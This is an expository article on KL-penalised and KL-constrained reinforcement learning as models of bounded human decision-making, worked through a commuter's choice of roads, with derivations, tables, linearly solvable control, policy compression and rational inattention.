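# Human-regularised and KL-constrained reinforcement learning as models of bounded human behaviour

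## Background: reward, policies and bounded rationality

Human-regularised and KL-constrained reinforcement learning model a decision-maker who seeks reward but is penalised for departing from a reference way of acting, or may depart from it only by a limited amount. Reinforcement learning is the study of how to find, by trial and error, a way of acting that earns high reward. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Psychologists and economists use models of this kind to describe people with limited time, attention and memory, and engineers use almost the same mathematics to train machines.

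A commuter who has driven the same road to work for years knows that a new road would get her there six minutes sooner, but on most mornings she still takes the old one. Perhaps she wants to avoid the mental effort of working out which lane to be in and whether the change is worth it that day. Perhaps she makes the usual turn out of habit, before the question occurs to her. Or perhaps she distrusts the new road because she has driven it only twice, both times in dry weather.

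These explanations all fit one template. Her reference policy is the set of probabilities that describes what she would do by default, such as taking the old road on nine mornings in ten. She then chooses the behaviour that minimises journey time plus a penalty, which grows as her behaviour moves away from the reference. If the explanation is effort, the reference is what she does without thinking and the penalty represents the effort of thinking. If it is habit, her past choices form the reference, so every trip on the new road shifts it. If it is distrust, the reference is the behaviour she has evidence about, and the penalty guards against errors in her estimates of other behaviour.

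Each explanation can produce the same log of her mornings, so we can't use the log to tell them apart, but we might be able to if her circumstances changed. If the obstacle is effort, a free hour to plan the route should affect her choice. If it is distrust, a month of published journey times should affect it. The effect of closing the old road for a few days would be harder to interpret, because the closure would give her practice and information at once.

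A strike on the London Underground provided an accidental test of whether commuters had already found their best routes. On 5 and 6 February 2014, it closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card data to follow 18,113 regular commuters. Among people who had made exactly the same trip every working morning before the strike, those who left their usual route during it were about five percentage points more likely than the rest to be travelling differently at the end of the sample. The routes they switched to had been available before the strike. Larcom and colleagues calculate that search costs could explain the delay only if trying the best untried route for one day cost a commuter more than £380. This assumes that the new route would save forty seconds a day for four years. They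 find such a high cost implausible and suggest that people experiment too little, possibly because they are too pessimistic about untried routes. The effect was also stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more. This gives some support to something like distrust of untried routes as an explanation, but the study did not test whether habit had kept people on their usual routes, and the version published in 2017 claims only that search costs "alone" are unlikely to account for the behaviour.

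### States, actions, rewards and policies

Researchers usually start modelling a choice like the commuter's with a Markov decision process. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) gives the standard form, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A state describes everything about the present situation that matters to the choice, such as "at the junction, eight o'clock, dry". The actions at the junction are taking the old road and taking the new one. The reward is a number for how well a step went, which here can be minus the minutes spent. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

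A policy π(a|s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The reference policy ρ(a|s) is another such rule.

Rewards along the way are a poor guide to a choice, because an action also determines where the person ends up. The action value, Q, takes in both. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, writes it in its simplest form as

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

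where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, V is the value of being in that state, and E denotes an average over what might happen. Suppose the old road takes 30 minutes and brings the commuter to a nearly full car park, where she circles for four more. The new road takes 26 minutes, and parking takes two. With γ set to 1, Q is −34 for the old road and −28 for the new one. The drives differ by four minutes and the action values by six.

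A fully observable Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. For this commuter, that policy is to take the new road every morning. Real people are less consistent, and the usual way to account for this is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q. Pitis calls this the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. But the model cannot represent the old road's special status. It always gives the better action the higher probability, so a commuter choosing between two roads would take the faster one on more than half of mornings. The model can explain a commuter who mostly takes the slower road only by assuming that they like it for some unstated reason. The Boltzmann-rational model is the special case in which the reference policy is uniform, favouring neither road, and the wider family is interesting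 largely because it allows other reference policies.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of departure from the reference policy is the KL divergence. In a single state it is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / ρ(a)],

with the sum running over the actions. For each action, take the ratio of its probability under the actual policy to its probability under the reference, take the logarithm, and average the results using the actual policy's probabilities. When there are many states, one also averages over the states the person visits.

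The commuter's reference policy is 0.9 for the old road and 0.1 for the new. Suppose she moves to an even split. Then the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

The answer is in nats if the logarithms are natural and in bits if they are to base 2. One nat is about 1.443 bits, so the same departure is 0.737 bits. The table shows this departure alongside those of three other policies, with the average number of minutes each policy saves compared with always taking the old road.

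| Probability of old road / new road | KL in nats | KL in bits | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.105 | 0.152 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 (the reference) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.737 | 3 |
| 0 / 1 | 2.303 | 3.322 | 6 |

The bottom row can be read as the number of bits fixed by committing to a road. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes devices that can rest in one of two positions, such as a door or a coin. Forcing a device into a position that had probability p fixes −log₂ p bits. Committing to a road that had probability 0.1 therefore fixes 3.32 bits, while committing to the old road, which had probability of about 0.9, fixes only 0.15.

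KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order in which the policies are compared. Swapping them, so that the average is weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, changes the value for the even split from 0.511 to 0.368 nats. In the original order, the divergence is infinite whenever the actual policy uses an action to which the reference gives probability zero. With this divergence as a penalty, a commuter whose reference policy left out the new road could never take it, however many minutes it saved. Modellers therefore need to make sure that the reference policy does not rule out too much.

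The remaining quantity is the penalty weight λ, which converts divergence into units of reward. At two minutes per nat, the even split scores 3 − 1.02 = 1.98 minutes and switching completely scores 6 − 4.61 = 1.39, so the even split is better. At five minutes per nat, both do worse than staying with the reference, which scores 0.6. The best policy of all has a short formula, which reweights the reference in favour of actions with higher value. A KL constraint instead caps the divergence, so a limit of one nat would forbid the complete switch whether the new road saved six minutes or sixty.

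### Bounded rationality

Bounded rationality means choosing as well as limited time, attention, memory or computation allow. The term dates from 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, but Herbert Simon had set out the programme two years earlier in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. The "economic man" of standard theory knows his options, ranks every outcome consistently and computes the best choice. Simon proposed replacing him with a chooser with only the information and computing power that real organisms have.

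In Simon's chess example, a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle game allows roughly 10²⁴ legal variations, but he found that he needed to consider fewer than 100 if he looked only for lines that led to clearly won positions. Someone who chooses this way searches until he finds an option that is good enough, instead of maximising. For example, a house seller might settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing.

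The KL-penalised models come from a different branch of the subject, which still treats people as optimisers but adds a penalty for the effort of deciding. An old objection is that a person who cannot work out the best action could hardly work out the best action *net of the effort of working it out*, which is a harder problem. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, reply that nobody needs to solve the harder problem. A chooser can draw candidate actions at random from the reference policy, put each to a pass-or-fail test that depends on its value, and act on one that passes. The resulting choices follow the KL-penalised optimum, although the chooser has only satisficed. Many economists claim only that people behave *as if* they solved the problem.

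### One formula, different claims

A descriptive model is a claim about what people do, so data can refute it. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses the KL cost in each state to predict how long a person takes to respond there.

A normative model is a claim about what people should do given their limits. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would call such advice "prescriptive", and keeps "normative" for the standard by which one judges a decision.) In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) derive expected utility minus a KL cost from axioms about choice and present it as a normative criterion. Evidence that people behave otherwise would not refute this criterion, but an argument that the cost of deciding has some other form might.

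Some engineering methods use the same formula without making any claim about minds. In the branch of control theory known as KL control, the penalty measures how far a controller pushes a physical system from the way it would move on its own, and it is justified if the controller works. Ortega and colleagues stress that the randomness in KL control comes from the environment, whereas in the bounded-rational interpretation it comes from the chooser's limited capacity to process information.

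These readings are easy to confuse, and the descriptive one is the easiest to claim on too little evidence. Ortega and colleagues point out that for any policy, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. So showing that a commuter's morning choices are optimal under a KL penalty is weak evidence for the descriptive reading if the modeller chose the reference policy and λ to fit those same choices. The evidence is stronger if the modeller estimated them in one setting and they predict her behaviour in another.

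The confusion arises partly because the formula has several origins. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed, as a model of human choice, that the odds of picking one option over another should not depend on what other options are available. If we also assume that only differences in value matter and that better options are more probable, the exponential rule of the Boltzmann-rational model follows. Pitis now uses a version of the same axiom to say how an artificial agent ought to choose. Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, published in 2003, brought limits on information processing into economics by treating attention as a scarce resource that people must divide among many sources of uncertainty. Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2006 arrived at closely related mathematics through control theory, with no psychological aim. From 2011 onwards, Ortega and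 Braun combined these ideas, interpreting divergence from a default policy as the resources used to make a decision.

### Cloning, self-play and the two uses in alignment

When records of human behaviour exist, researchers commonly obtain the reference policy by behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the recorded actions. If the commuter took the old road on 90 of 100 recorded mornings, a cloned policy gives that road probability 0.9 in that state. With richer data, the policy can also take account of weather, time and traffic. Cloning copies mistakes as well as skill, and it is least reliable in situations that are rare in the records.

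In self-play, an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself, without human records, and improves because its partners improve with it. In a game such as chess, this can produce play far beyond the human level. When the agent has to coordinate with people, however, it can fail because it has learned a convention they don't share. For example, two cars that meet at a bridge wide enough for one can cross safely if both drivers expect the uphill car to wait, or if both expect the downhill car to wait. Copies of one agent can settle on either rule, but the agent can then collide with a human who follows the other.

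One use of these ideas in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, is interpreting people's behaviour. An observer who assumes the commuter is a perfect optimiser must conclude that she prefers the old road, and a navigation assistant built on that conclusion would keep recommending it. An observer who allows for a penalty can consider that she wants the shorter journey but has not yet made the change. Zhu and colleagues apply the idea to assistants that propose edits to a design or a piece of code. A user may reject a proposal because it is bad or because it is too large a change to check, and the assistant should distinguish between these reasons. So far they have tested this only in simulation.

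The other use is to keep an agent's behaviour close to that of people. In human-regularised reinforcement learning, the designer trains a reference policy to imitate human data, then trains the agent to seek reward with a penalty for departing from that policy. Developers of language models apply a similar penalty during training, though whether it keeps a system safe is a separate question. In the bridge example, an agent trained this way can still learn to brake later and cross more smoothly, but the penalty gives it a reason to keep to the rule that human drivers follow.

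## The KL-penalised objective and the behaviour it predicts

Suppose the commuter has a third way to work, a scenic road. One unit of reward is six minutes saved relative to her usual road, which has an action value of 0. The new road is six minutes faster, so its value is 1, and the scenic road is six minutes slower, so its value is −1. Her reference policy assigns a probability of 0.80 to the usual road, 0.15 to the new road and 0.05 to the scenic road.

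In a single state like this one, the KL-penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log [π(a) / ρ(a)].

The first sum is the expected action value and the second is KL(π‖ρ).

### Solving for the best policy

Q(a) is the same thing as λ log exp(Q(a)/λ), so the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −λ Σ π(a) log [π(a) / (ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ))].

The terms ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) are almost a policy, except that they need not add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide each of them by it:

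π\*(a) = ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

Putting π\* back into the objective leaves

J(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π\*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. Its score is

V = λ log Σ ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

Ortega and colleagues call V the certainty-equivalent, meaning the value of a sure option that would be as good as having the choice. They also point out that π\* has the form of a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(Q(a)/λ) as the evidence.

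For the commuter at λ = 1, when one nat counts as much as six minutes, the three terms are 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 for the usual road, 0.15 × 2.718 = 0.408 for the new one and 0.05 × 0.368 = 0.018 for the scenic one. They add up to 1.226, and dividing each by this total gives the second row of the table.

| λ | Usual road | New road | Scenic road | KL in nats | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
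| 1 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.015 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | under 0.0001 | 1.89 | 0.81 |

We can check that the second row is a maximum by subtracting λ log [π(a)/ρ(a)], each road's contribution to the penalty, from that road's action value. The usual road comes to 0 + 0.204, the new road to 1 − 0.796 and the scenic road to −1 + 1.204. All three equal 0.204, which is V, so she cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one road to another.

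As λ grows, exp(Q(a)/λ) approaches 1 for every road, so the policy approaches the reference policy and V approaches 0.10, the average action value under that policy. As λ shrinks towards zero, the probability of choosing the best road approaches 1 and V approaches the maximum action value, 1. The new road and the usual one are equally likely when 0.15 exp(1/λ) = 0.80, at λ ≈ 0.60, and the new road is more likely below that value. If the reference policy is uniform, it cancels out of the formula and leaves the Boltzmann-rational model. Under that model, the commuter would take the new road on about two mornings in three at λ = 1.

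π\* is also a Boltzmann-rational policy in which each action has a bonus of λ log ρ(a). At λ = 1, the bonus for the usual road is 1.67 units larger than the bonus for the new one, which is equivalent to ten minutes. A commuter who has no default but likes the usual road more by that amount would make exactly the same choices. The two explanations predict different choices if λ changes. If it falls to 0.5, the commuter with a default takes the new road more often than the usual one. The commuter who likes the usual road takes it nearly four times as often as the new one, up from twice as often, because a lower λ makes her choices follow her preferences more closely. An experimenter who can make deliberation easier without changing the value of either road can therefore distinguish a default from a preference.

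### A price or a limit

Limiting how far the policy π can depart from ρ produces the same family of policies. In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016) model an agent limited to K bits of deliberation, which maximises expected reward subject to KL(π‖ρ) ≤ K. They rewrite this constraint as a penalty whose weight comes from a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is the penalty per bit at which an agent free to exceed the limit would choose to use exactly K bits.

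One half of the equivalence is easy to show. At λ = 1, the commuter's best policy has a divergence of 0.114 nats. Any policy that earned more reward without diverging more would have a higher J, so no such policy exists. The best policy at λ = 1 is therefore also the best under a limit of 0.114 nats.

The other half, going from a limit to a penalty weight, is harder to prove. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves it for language-model training, with the divergence measured on the distribution of outcomes that a policy produces. The proof needs at least one policy strictly inside the limit. The commuter has one whenever the limit is above zero, because the reference policy has zero divergence. So for every such limit that rules out the unpenalised optimum, some positive penalty weight gives the same policy, and that policy's divergence equals the limit.

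There are exceptions at both extremes. Always taking the new road has a divergence of −ln 0.15, or 1.90 nats. A looser limit doesn't constrain her, so the penalty weight is zero. A limit of zero forces her to follow the reference policy exactly, which no finite penalty weight does unless all the roads are equally good.

The penalty coefficient is also the rate at which the commuter would gain from a slightly looser KL limit. Raising the limit by 0.01 nats would save her about 0.01 units, or 3.6 seconds a morning, if the limit were 0.114 nats, and half as much if it were 0.50 nats.

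These results hold for one fixed set of action values and no longer hold when the stakes change. Suppose she has an early meeting and every minute counts double, so the action values are 0, 2 and −2. Piray and Daw (2021) note in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* that rescaling the rewards has the same effect as rescaling λ. With λ still at 1, she therefore behaves as she did at λ = 0.5 in the table. She takes the new road on 58% of such mornings instead of 33%, and her divergence rises from 0.11 to 0.50 nats.

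With a fixed limit of 0.114 nats, doubling the action values does not change her behaviour. It doubles the expected reward of every policy she is allowed, so the best policy stays the same and she still takes the new road 33% of the time. Only the multiplier changes, from 1 to 2. This insensitivity to the stakes seems wrong as a description of effort, which people can usually increase when it is worthwhile, but more plausible for a capacity they cannot expand at will.

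A limit on the *average* divergence over many mornings lies in between. Suppose that Mondays have double stakes and Tuesdays ordinary ones, and that the commuter's divergence may average 0.114 nats over the two. The best plan uses the same penalty weight on both days, about 1.6. She takes the new road on 39% of Mondays and 25% of Tuesdays, and Monday's higher stakes leave less of the allowed divergence for Tuesday. If the penalty weight were instead fixed at 1, the figures would be 58% and 33%, and Monday's stakes would not affect Tuesday's choice. Distinguishing these models requires data from mornings with different stakes.

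The difference between fixing the penalty weight and fixing a limit on the divergence also matters in engineering practice. In *Trust-PCL* (2017), a method for training agents on continuous control tasks, the penalty weight has to suit the rewards of each environment and change during training as the agent improves and its rewards shift. The method instead lets the engineer choose a limit and searches for the λ that comes closest to meeting it. *SPO* (2024), another training algorithm, also uses a limit, because it is less sensitive to the scale of the reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes a cruder scheme, which halves the weight after an update if the divergence is below two thirds of the target and doubles it if the divergence is more than one and a half times the target. These methods show in practice that the penalty weight must keep changing to hold the divergence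 to a limit. They are not evidence about people, because their reference is an earlier version of the agent's own policy, and the last of them also takes the divergence in the opposite direction.

### Decisions in sequence

Most decisions lead to further decisions, and each of those may carry its own penalty. The one-step solution extends to this case:

V(s) = λ log Σ ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

The action value Q(s,a) is still R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], but V(s′) is now the value of the next state minus the penalties the person will incur from there on. The best policy in each state is still ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ), divided by its sum over actions. As λ approaches zero, the log of the sum becomes a maximum and the equation becomes the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for an unbounded planner.

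V appears on both sides of the equation because Q contains it. It is usually solved for by starting from any guess, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess and repeating. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that this converges to a unique solution if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. Their proof covers a more general agent that may also be uncertain about its model of the world.

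When the number of steps is finite, working backwards is simpler. Ortega and Braun solve a two-step problem by solving the inner choice first, then adding the suitably scaled log of its normalising total to the utility of the outer choice. Suppose λ and γ both equal 1, and a commuter's reference policy at the first junction gives probability 0.8 to the usual road, which is worth 0, and 0.2 to a new road that leads to a fork. At the fork, the left branch is a short cut worth 2, with a reference probability of 0.1, and the right branch is worth 0, with a reference probability of 0.9.

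The calculation starts at the fork, where the two terms are 0.1 × e² = 0.739 for the short cut and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the alternative, which add up to 1.639. So she would take the short cut 45% of the time, and being at the fork is worth ln 1.639, or 0.494. This is now the action value of the new road at the first junction, where the terms are 0.8 for the usual road and 0.2 × e^0.494 = 0.328 for the new one. She therefore takes the new road 29% of the time.

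If the commuter ignored the penalty at the fork but still applied it at the first junction, she would value the new road at 2 and choose it 65% of the time. If she instead assumed that she would follow her defaults at the fork, she would value it at 0.2 and choose it 23% of the time. The recursive equation gives a figure between the two because she expects to overcome her defaults only partly at the fork, and to incur a penalty for doing so.

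So a default at one junction affects behaviour at another. Suppose a colleague's directions raise the reference probability of the short cut from 0.1 to 0.5, while the first junction itself stays the same. The fork is now worth 1.43, and the commuter takes the new road 51% of the time. A modeller looking only at the first junction would probably conclude that she had started to value her time more.

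### Linearly solvable problems

Sequential problems are hard to solve because the best action now depends on the best actions later. In the Bellman equation, this dependence appears as a maximum over actions at every state. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* identifies a class of problems in which the KL penalty removes this difficulty.

He lets the controller set the probabilities of the next states directly, instead of choosing among a list of actions. The reference is then the motion of the system left to itself, which *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) calls its *passive dynamics*. In the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, which is the example in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), every deviation from the passive dynamics takes energy. The remaining reward depends only on the state,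 and there is no discounting. With ρ(s′|s) for the passive dynamics, the value equation becomes

V(s) = R(s) + λ log Σ ρ(s′|s) exp(V(s′)/λ).

Now divide by λ, take the exponential of both sides and write z(s) for exp(V(s)/λ). The logarithm disappears:

z(s) = exp(R(s)/λ) Σ ρ(s′|s) z(s′).

Each z is a weighted sum of the z's of the states that can follow, and the weights do not depend on the controller's choices, so the z's solve a system of linear equations. In the fork example, z is 1 for arriving by either slow route and e² for arriving by the short cut. At the fork it is 0.1 × e² + 0.9 × 1 = 1.639, and at the first junction it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.639 = 1.128. The value of the whole problem is the logarithm of 1.128, which is 0.120.

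Linearity makes solutions reusable. If the exponentiated final rewards of a new task are a weighted sum of those of some old tasks, then the new task's z is the same weighted sum of the old z's. *Hierarchy through Composition* uses this to let an agent act immediately on a task it has not been trained on. Todorov himself was interested in speed, and found that the number of iterations needed to solve randomly generated problems did not grow systematically with the number of states.

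Piray and Daw propose that the brain uses the same shortcut. In their model, the brain stores a map of how likely each state is to lead to each other state under the reference policy, weighted by the costs along the way. When a goal changes, the brain can reuse this map and multiply it by the new exponentiated rewards. In an earlier experiment, people learned a three-stage task and then discovered a large reward at an end state they had previously avoided. Many changed their first choice, although they had never travelled from the start to the new reward. The model reproduces this in simulations, and it achieved nearly the lowest possible cost in a decision tree seven levels deep. Exhaustive planning would also produce the same change in first choice, so the experiment is mainly evidence against theories in which people reuse old action values or old expectations about where they will end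 up.

If later rewards are discounted, the shortcut no longer gives a linear equation, because z(s′) is raised to the power γ, although Todorov reports that repeated substitution still converges quickly. A more serious limit is the assumption that the chooser controls the next state. Piray and Daw give an example in which both actions in one state lead to +10 or −10 with equal probability, so the state is worth 0 on average. The linear solution assumes that the chooser can influence the outcome by accepting a KL penalty, and at λ = 1 it values the state at 9.3. A person who planned this way would choose that state over one with a better average. Piray and Daw predict that people will either make this mistake or avoid it by planning more slowly, but in 2021 they knew of no test of this prediction.

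### Errors, stakes and actions that never occur

The formula allows errors, but an action's probability falls smoothly as the action gets worse or less familiar. At λ = 1 the commuter still takes the scenic road on about three mornings in 200, although it is the worst option. A low reward alone never reduces an action's probability to zero, because near zero each further reduction raises the KL penalty by more, per unit of probability, than any finite gain in reward can offset.

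The objective also predicts that errors should become rarer when more depends on being right. In the Stroop task, people see the name of one colour printed in ink of another and have to name the ink. Reading the word is the more practised response, and people make more errors than when word and ink agree. Piray and Daw treat reading as the action favoured by the reference policy. Their simulations reproduce both this pattern and the result of an experiment in which promising money for correct answers reduced the errors. Many theories of effort would predict the effect of money, but a KL constraint with a fixed limit would not if the limit was binding, because people would already be departing from their defaults as far as they could.

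The formula is easier to refute when the stakes take several known values. At λ = 1 the odds of the new road against the usual one are 0.51 to 1. They rise to 1.39 with doubled stakes and to 3.77 with tripled stakes, a factor of e each time. Measurements at two levels give estimates of λ and the ratio of the two reference probabilities, so a third level can test the formula. Closing the scenic road should not change these odds. Since π\*(a)/ρ(a) always rises with Q(a), no value of λ can explain a commuter who moves away from the new road and towards the scenic one. This last test requires the modeller to know her reference policy from some other source.

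*Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Todorov, 2014) requires the controller to give zero probability to any action that has zero reference probability. This makes sense in physics, where such an action would require an impossible transition, but it usually doesn't for people. A commuter who has never taken a certain road in a hundred recorded mornings might still take it tomorrow if her job depended on it. A modeller therefore has to give that road some small reference probability, and the records provide little evidence of how small it should be. At λ = 1, a road with a reference probability of one in a thousand would have to save her 40 minutes before she was as likely to take it as her usual road. At one in a million, it would have to save her 82 minutes.

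## Cognitive cost as information

So far the commuter's penalty has been a term in a formula. If it represents mental effort, there must be a reason why effort follows the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities rather than the minutes she spends thinking or the number of roads she compares. Some premises of the usual argument are axioms, which a modeller adopts because they seem reasonable, and others are claims about brains that could be false.

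The argument starts from the idea that deliberation turns a prior tendency into a choice. Deliberating can change the commuter's probability of taking each road, and the model counts only that change as effort. This choice of measure leaves out any deliberation that doesn't change the probabilities. If a commuter agonises for ten minutes every morning and always ends up with the probabilities she started with, the model assigns her zero effort.

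The logarithm comes from an axiom about how efforts add up. Suppose that committing to an option that had probability p takes effort f(p), and that the commuter also has to choose her lunch, independently of her route. If making both choices takes the sum of the efforts of making each, then f(pq) = f(p) + f(q), and the only well-behaved function with this property is a multiple of −log p. With a further assumption about how to average over partial commitments, the result is the KL divergence. The additivity is an assumption, not a finding from measurements of people, and it may not hold for them, since two decisions made at once might interfere with each other.

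The axioms do not cover the empirical claims that people have a default of this kind before they deliberate, that moving away from it uses up something in the brain, and that they dislike using it up.

### Drawing candidates until one passes

Ortega and colleagues propose a mechanism that would make the divergence matter, in which the agent draws candidate actions from the reference policy until one passes a test. To produce the KL-penalised optimum, the test must accept action a with probability exp((Q(a) − Q_max)/λ), where Q_max is the value of the best action.

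In the three-road example, the usual, new and scenic roads have reference probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and values of 0, 1 and −1. At λ = 1, the commuter always accepts the new road if it comes to mind. She accepts the usual road 37% of the time and the scenic road 14% of the time. A draw therefore succeeds with probability 0.80 × 0.368 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.135 = 0.451. The new road makes up 0.15/0.451 of the successes, or 33%, as the formula gave. She needs 2.2 draws on average to accept a road.

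| λ | KL in nats | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 6.7 |

The work grows faster than the divergence. The average number of draws equals the largest of the ratios π\*(a)/ρ(a), and the KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of those ratios, so the number of draws is always at least e^KL. Choosing a road with a reference probability of one in a thousand takes about a thousand draws, for a divergence of 6.9 nats. If the probability is one in a million, the divergence only doubles, to 13.8 nats, but the number of draws rises to about a million. If the commuter considered candidates one at a time, with equal effort for each, her penalty ought to rise exponentially with the divergence, and the KL-penalised objective would penalise unusual choices far too little.

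Ortega and colleagues point out that the decision-maker can test many candidates in parallel, because the test never compares one candidate with another. They also simulated a choice among a million options and found that the search effort was roughly proportional to 1/λ. It did not depend on the number of options, provided that the proportions of good and bad ones stayed the same. This makes the mechanism attractive as a model of a limited mind.

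A constant penalty per nat or bit fits better with a different mechanism, in which the brain stores each response as a code and reads it one binary digit at a time. Each digit halves the remaining possibilities, so reading time is proportional to the number of bits. Both mechanisms are consistent with the mathematics, and only experiments can show whether the brain uses either.

### Policy complexity

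An experimenter rarely knows what someone's reference policy is. One way round this is to use the person's own average behaviour. If situation s occurs with probability P(s), the overall probability of action a is

P(a) = Σ P(s) π(a|s),

which is called the marginal action distribution. Policy complexity is the mutual information between situations and actions:

I(S;A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / P(a)].

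The inner sum is the KL divergence of the policy in situation s from the marginal distribution. Policy complexity is therefore the average KL divergence when the reference policy is the person's own marginal action distribution. For any other fixed reference ρ, we can split log [π(a|s)/ρ(a)] into log [π(a|s)/P(a)] + log [P(a)/ρ(a)] and average, which gives

average KL from ρ = I(S;A) + KL(P‖ρ).

The last term is never negative, so no fixed reference makes the average penalty smaller than the marginal distribution does.

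Suppose the new road is better on dry mornings, the old road is better on wet ones, and half of all mornings are wet. A commuter takes the better road 80% of the time in either weather. Overall she takes each road half the time, and her policy complexity is 0.28 bits. If her reference policy were instead fixed at 0.8 for the old road and 0.2 for the new, she would match it exactly on wet mornings and depart from it by 1.2 bits on dry ones. The average is 0.60 bits, of which 0.28 is policy complexity and 0.32 is the difference between her overall habits and the reference. Someone who takes the old road every day has a policy complexity of zero, and so does someone who tosses a coin every morning, because their choices don't depend on the weather.

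Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, describe people as limited in how complex a policy they can use. To stay within the limit they "compress" the policy, making their actions depend less on the situation. The best compressed policy is

π\*(a|s) ∝ P\*(a) exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

which is the familiar formula with the marginal distribution as the reference. The catch is that P\* is itself the average of π\*. An iterative method called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the solution by guessing P\*, computing the policy, averaging it to get a new P\*, and repeating. In this respect, policy compression differs from a model with a fixed default. As Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, emphasise, the reference here adapts to the task.

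### The reward-complexity frontier

The reward-complexity frontier is the highest reward that anyone could earn at each level of complexity. One task in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) has a frontier simple enough to work out by hand. People see one of four equally common images and press one of four keys. Each image has a different correct key, which earns a reward with probability 0.75, while any other key earns one with probability 0.25.

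By symmetry, the best policy at any complexity presses the right key with some probability p and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other three keys. Its expected reward is 0.25 + 0.5p per trial. The last column of the table gives the penalty on complexity, in reward per bit, at which each policy is best.

| Probability of the right key | Complexity in bits | Reward per trial | Price per bit |
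|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 | no finite price |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.500 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.625 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 1.37 | 0.700 | 0.11 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.750 | 0 |

The first 0.21 bits add 0.125 units of reward, but the last 0.63 bits add only 0.05. A person for whom using information takes any effort should therefore settle for less than perfect performance.

Most participants in experiments of this kind fall near the frontier, but in a symmetrical task this is weak evidence for the theory. Anyone who presses the right key equally often for every image, and whose mistakes are spread evenly over the other keys, is exactly on the frontier, whether the mistakes come from saving effort, forgetting or slips in pressing the keys.

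Asymmetrical tasks are more informative. Suppose a task has three equally common images and three keys, A, B and C. Key A is correct for two of the images, B is correct for the third, and C is never correct. A correct press earns one point and a wrong press earns nothing. With a penalty of half a point per bit, the best policy presses A on 93% of trials with the first two images. On the third image, it presses B 53% of the time and A 47% of the time, and it never presses C for any image.

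The Boltzmann-rational model with the same λ presses the right key two thirds of the time for every image and splits its mistakes evenly between the other two. This policy has slightly higher complexity (0.21 bits against 0.20) and earns less, 0.67 points a trial against 0.80. So policy compression predicts that when people go wrong on the odd image out, they press the key that is right for the other images. It also allows key C to disappear completely, because the reference probability of C shrinks to zero along with its use. With a fixed reference policy, a bad action only becomes rare.

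### Rational inattention

Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention penalises information in the same way. A shopper who does not know which of several insurance plans is best can learn as much about them as she likes, but each bit of information lowers her payoff by a fixed amount. In 2015 the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that her choices follow the formula above, with P\* reflecting what she believed before learning. Options that look unpromising in advance can drop out of consideration, like key C.

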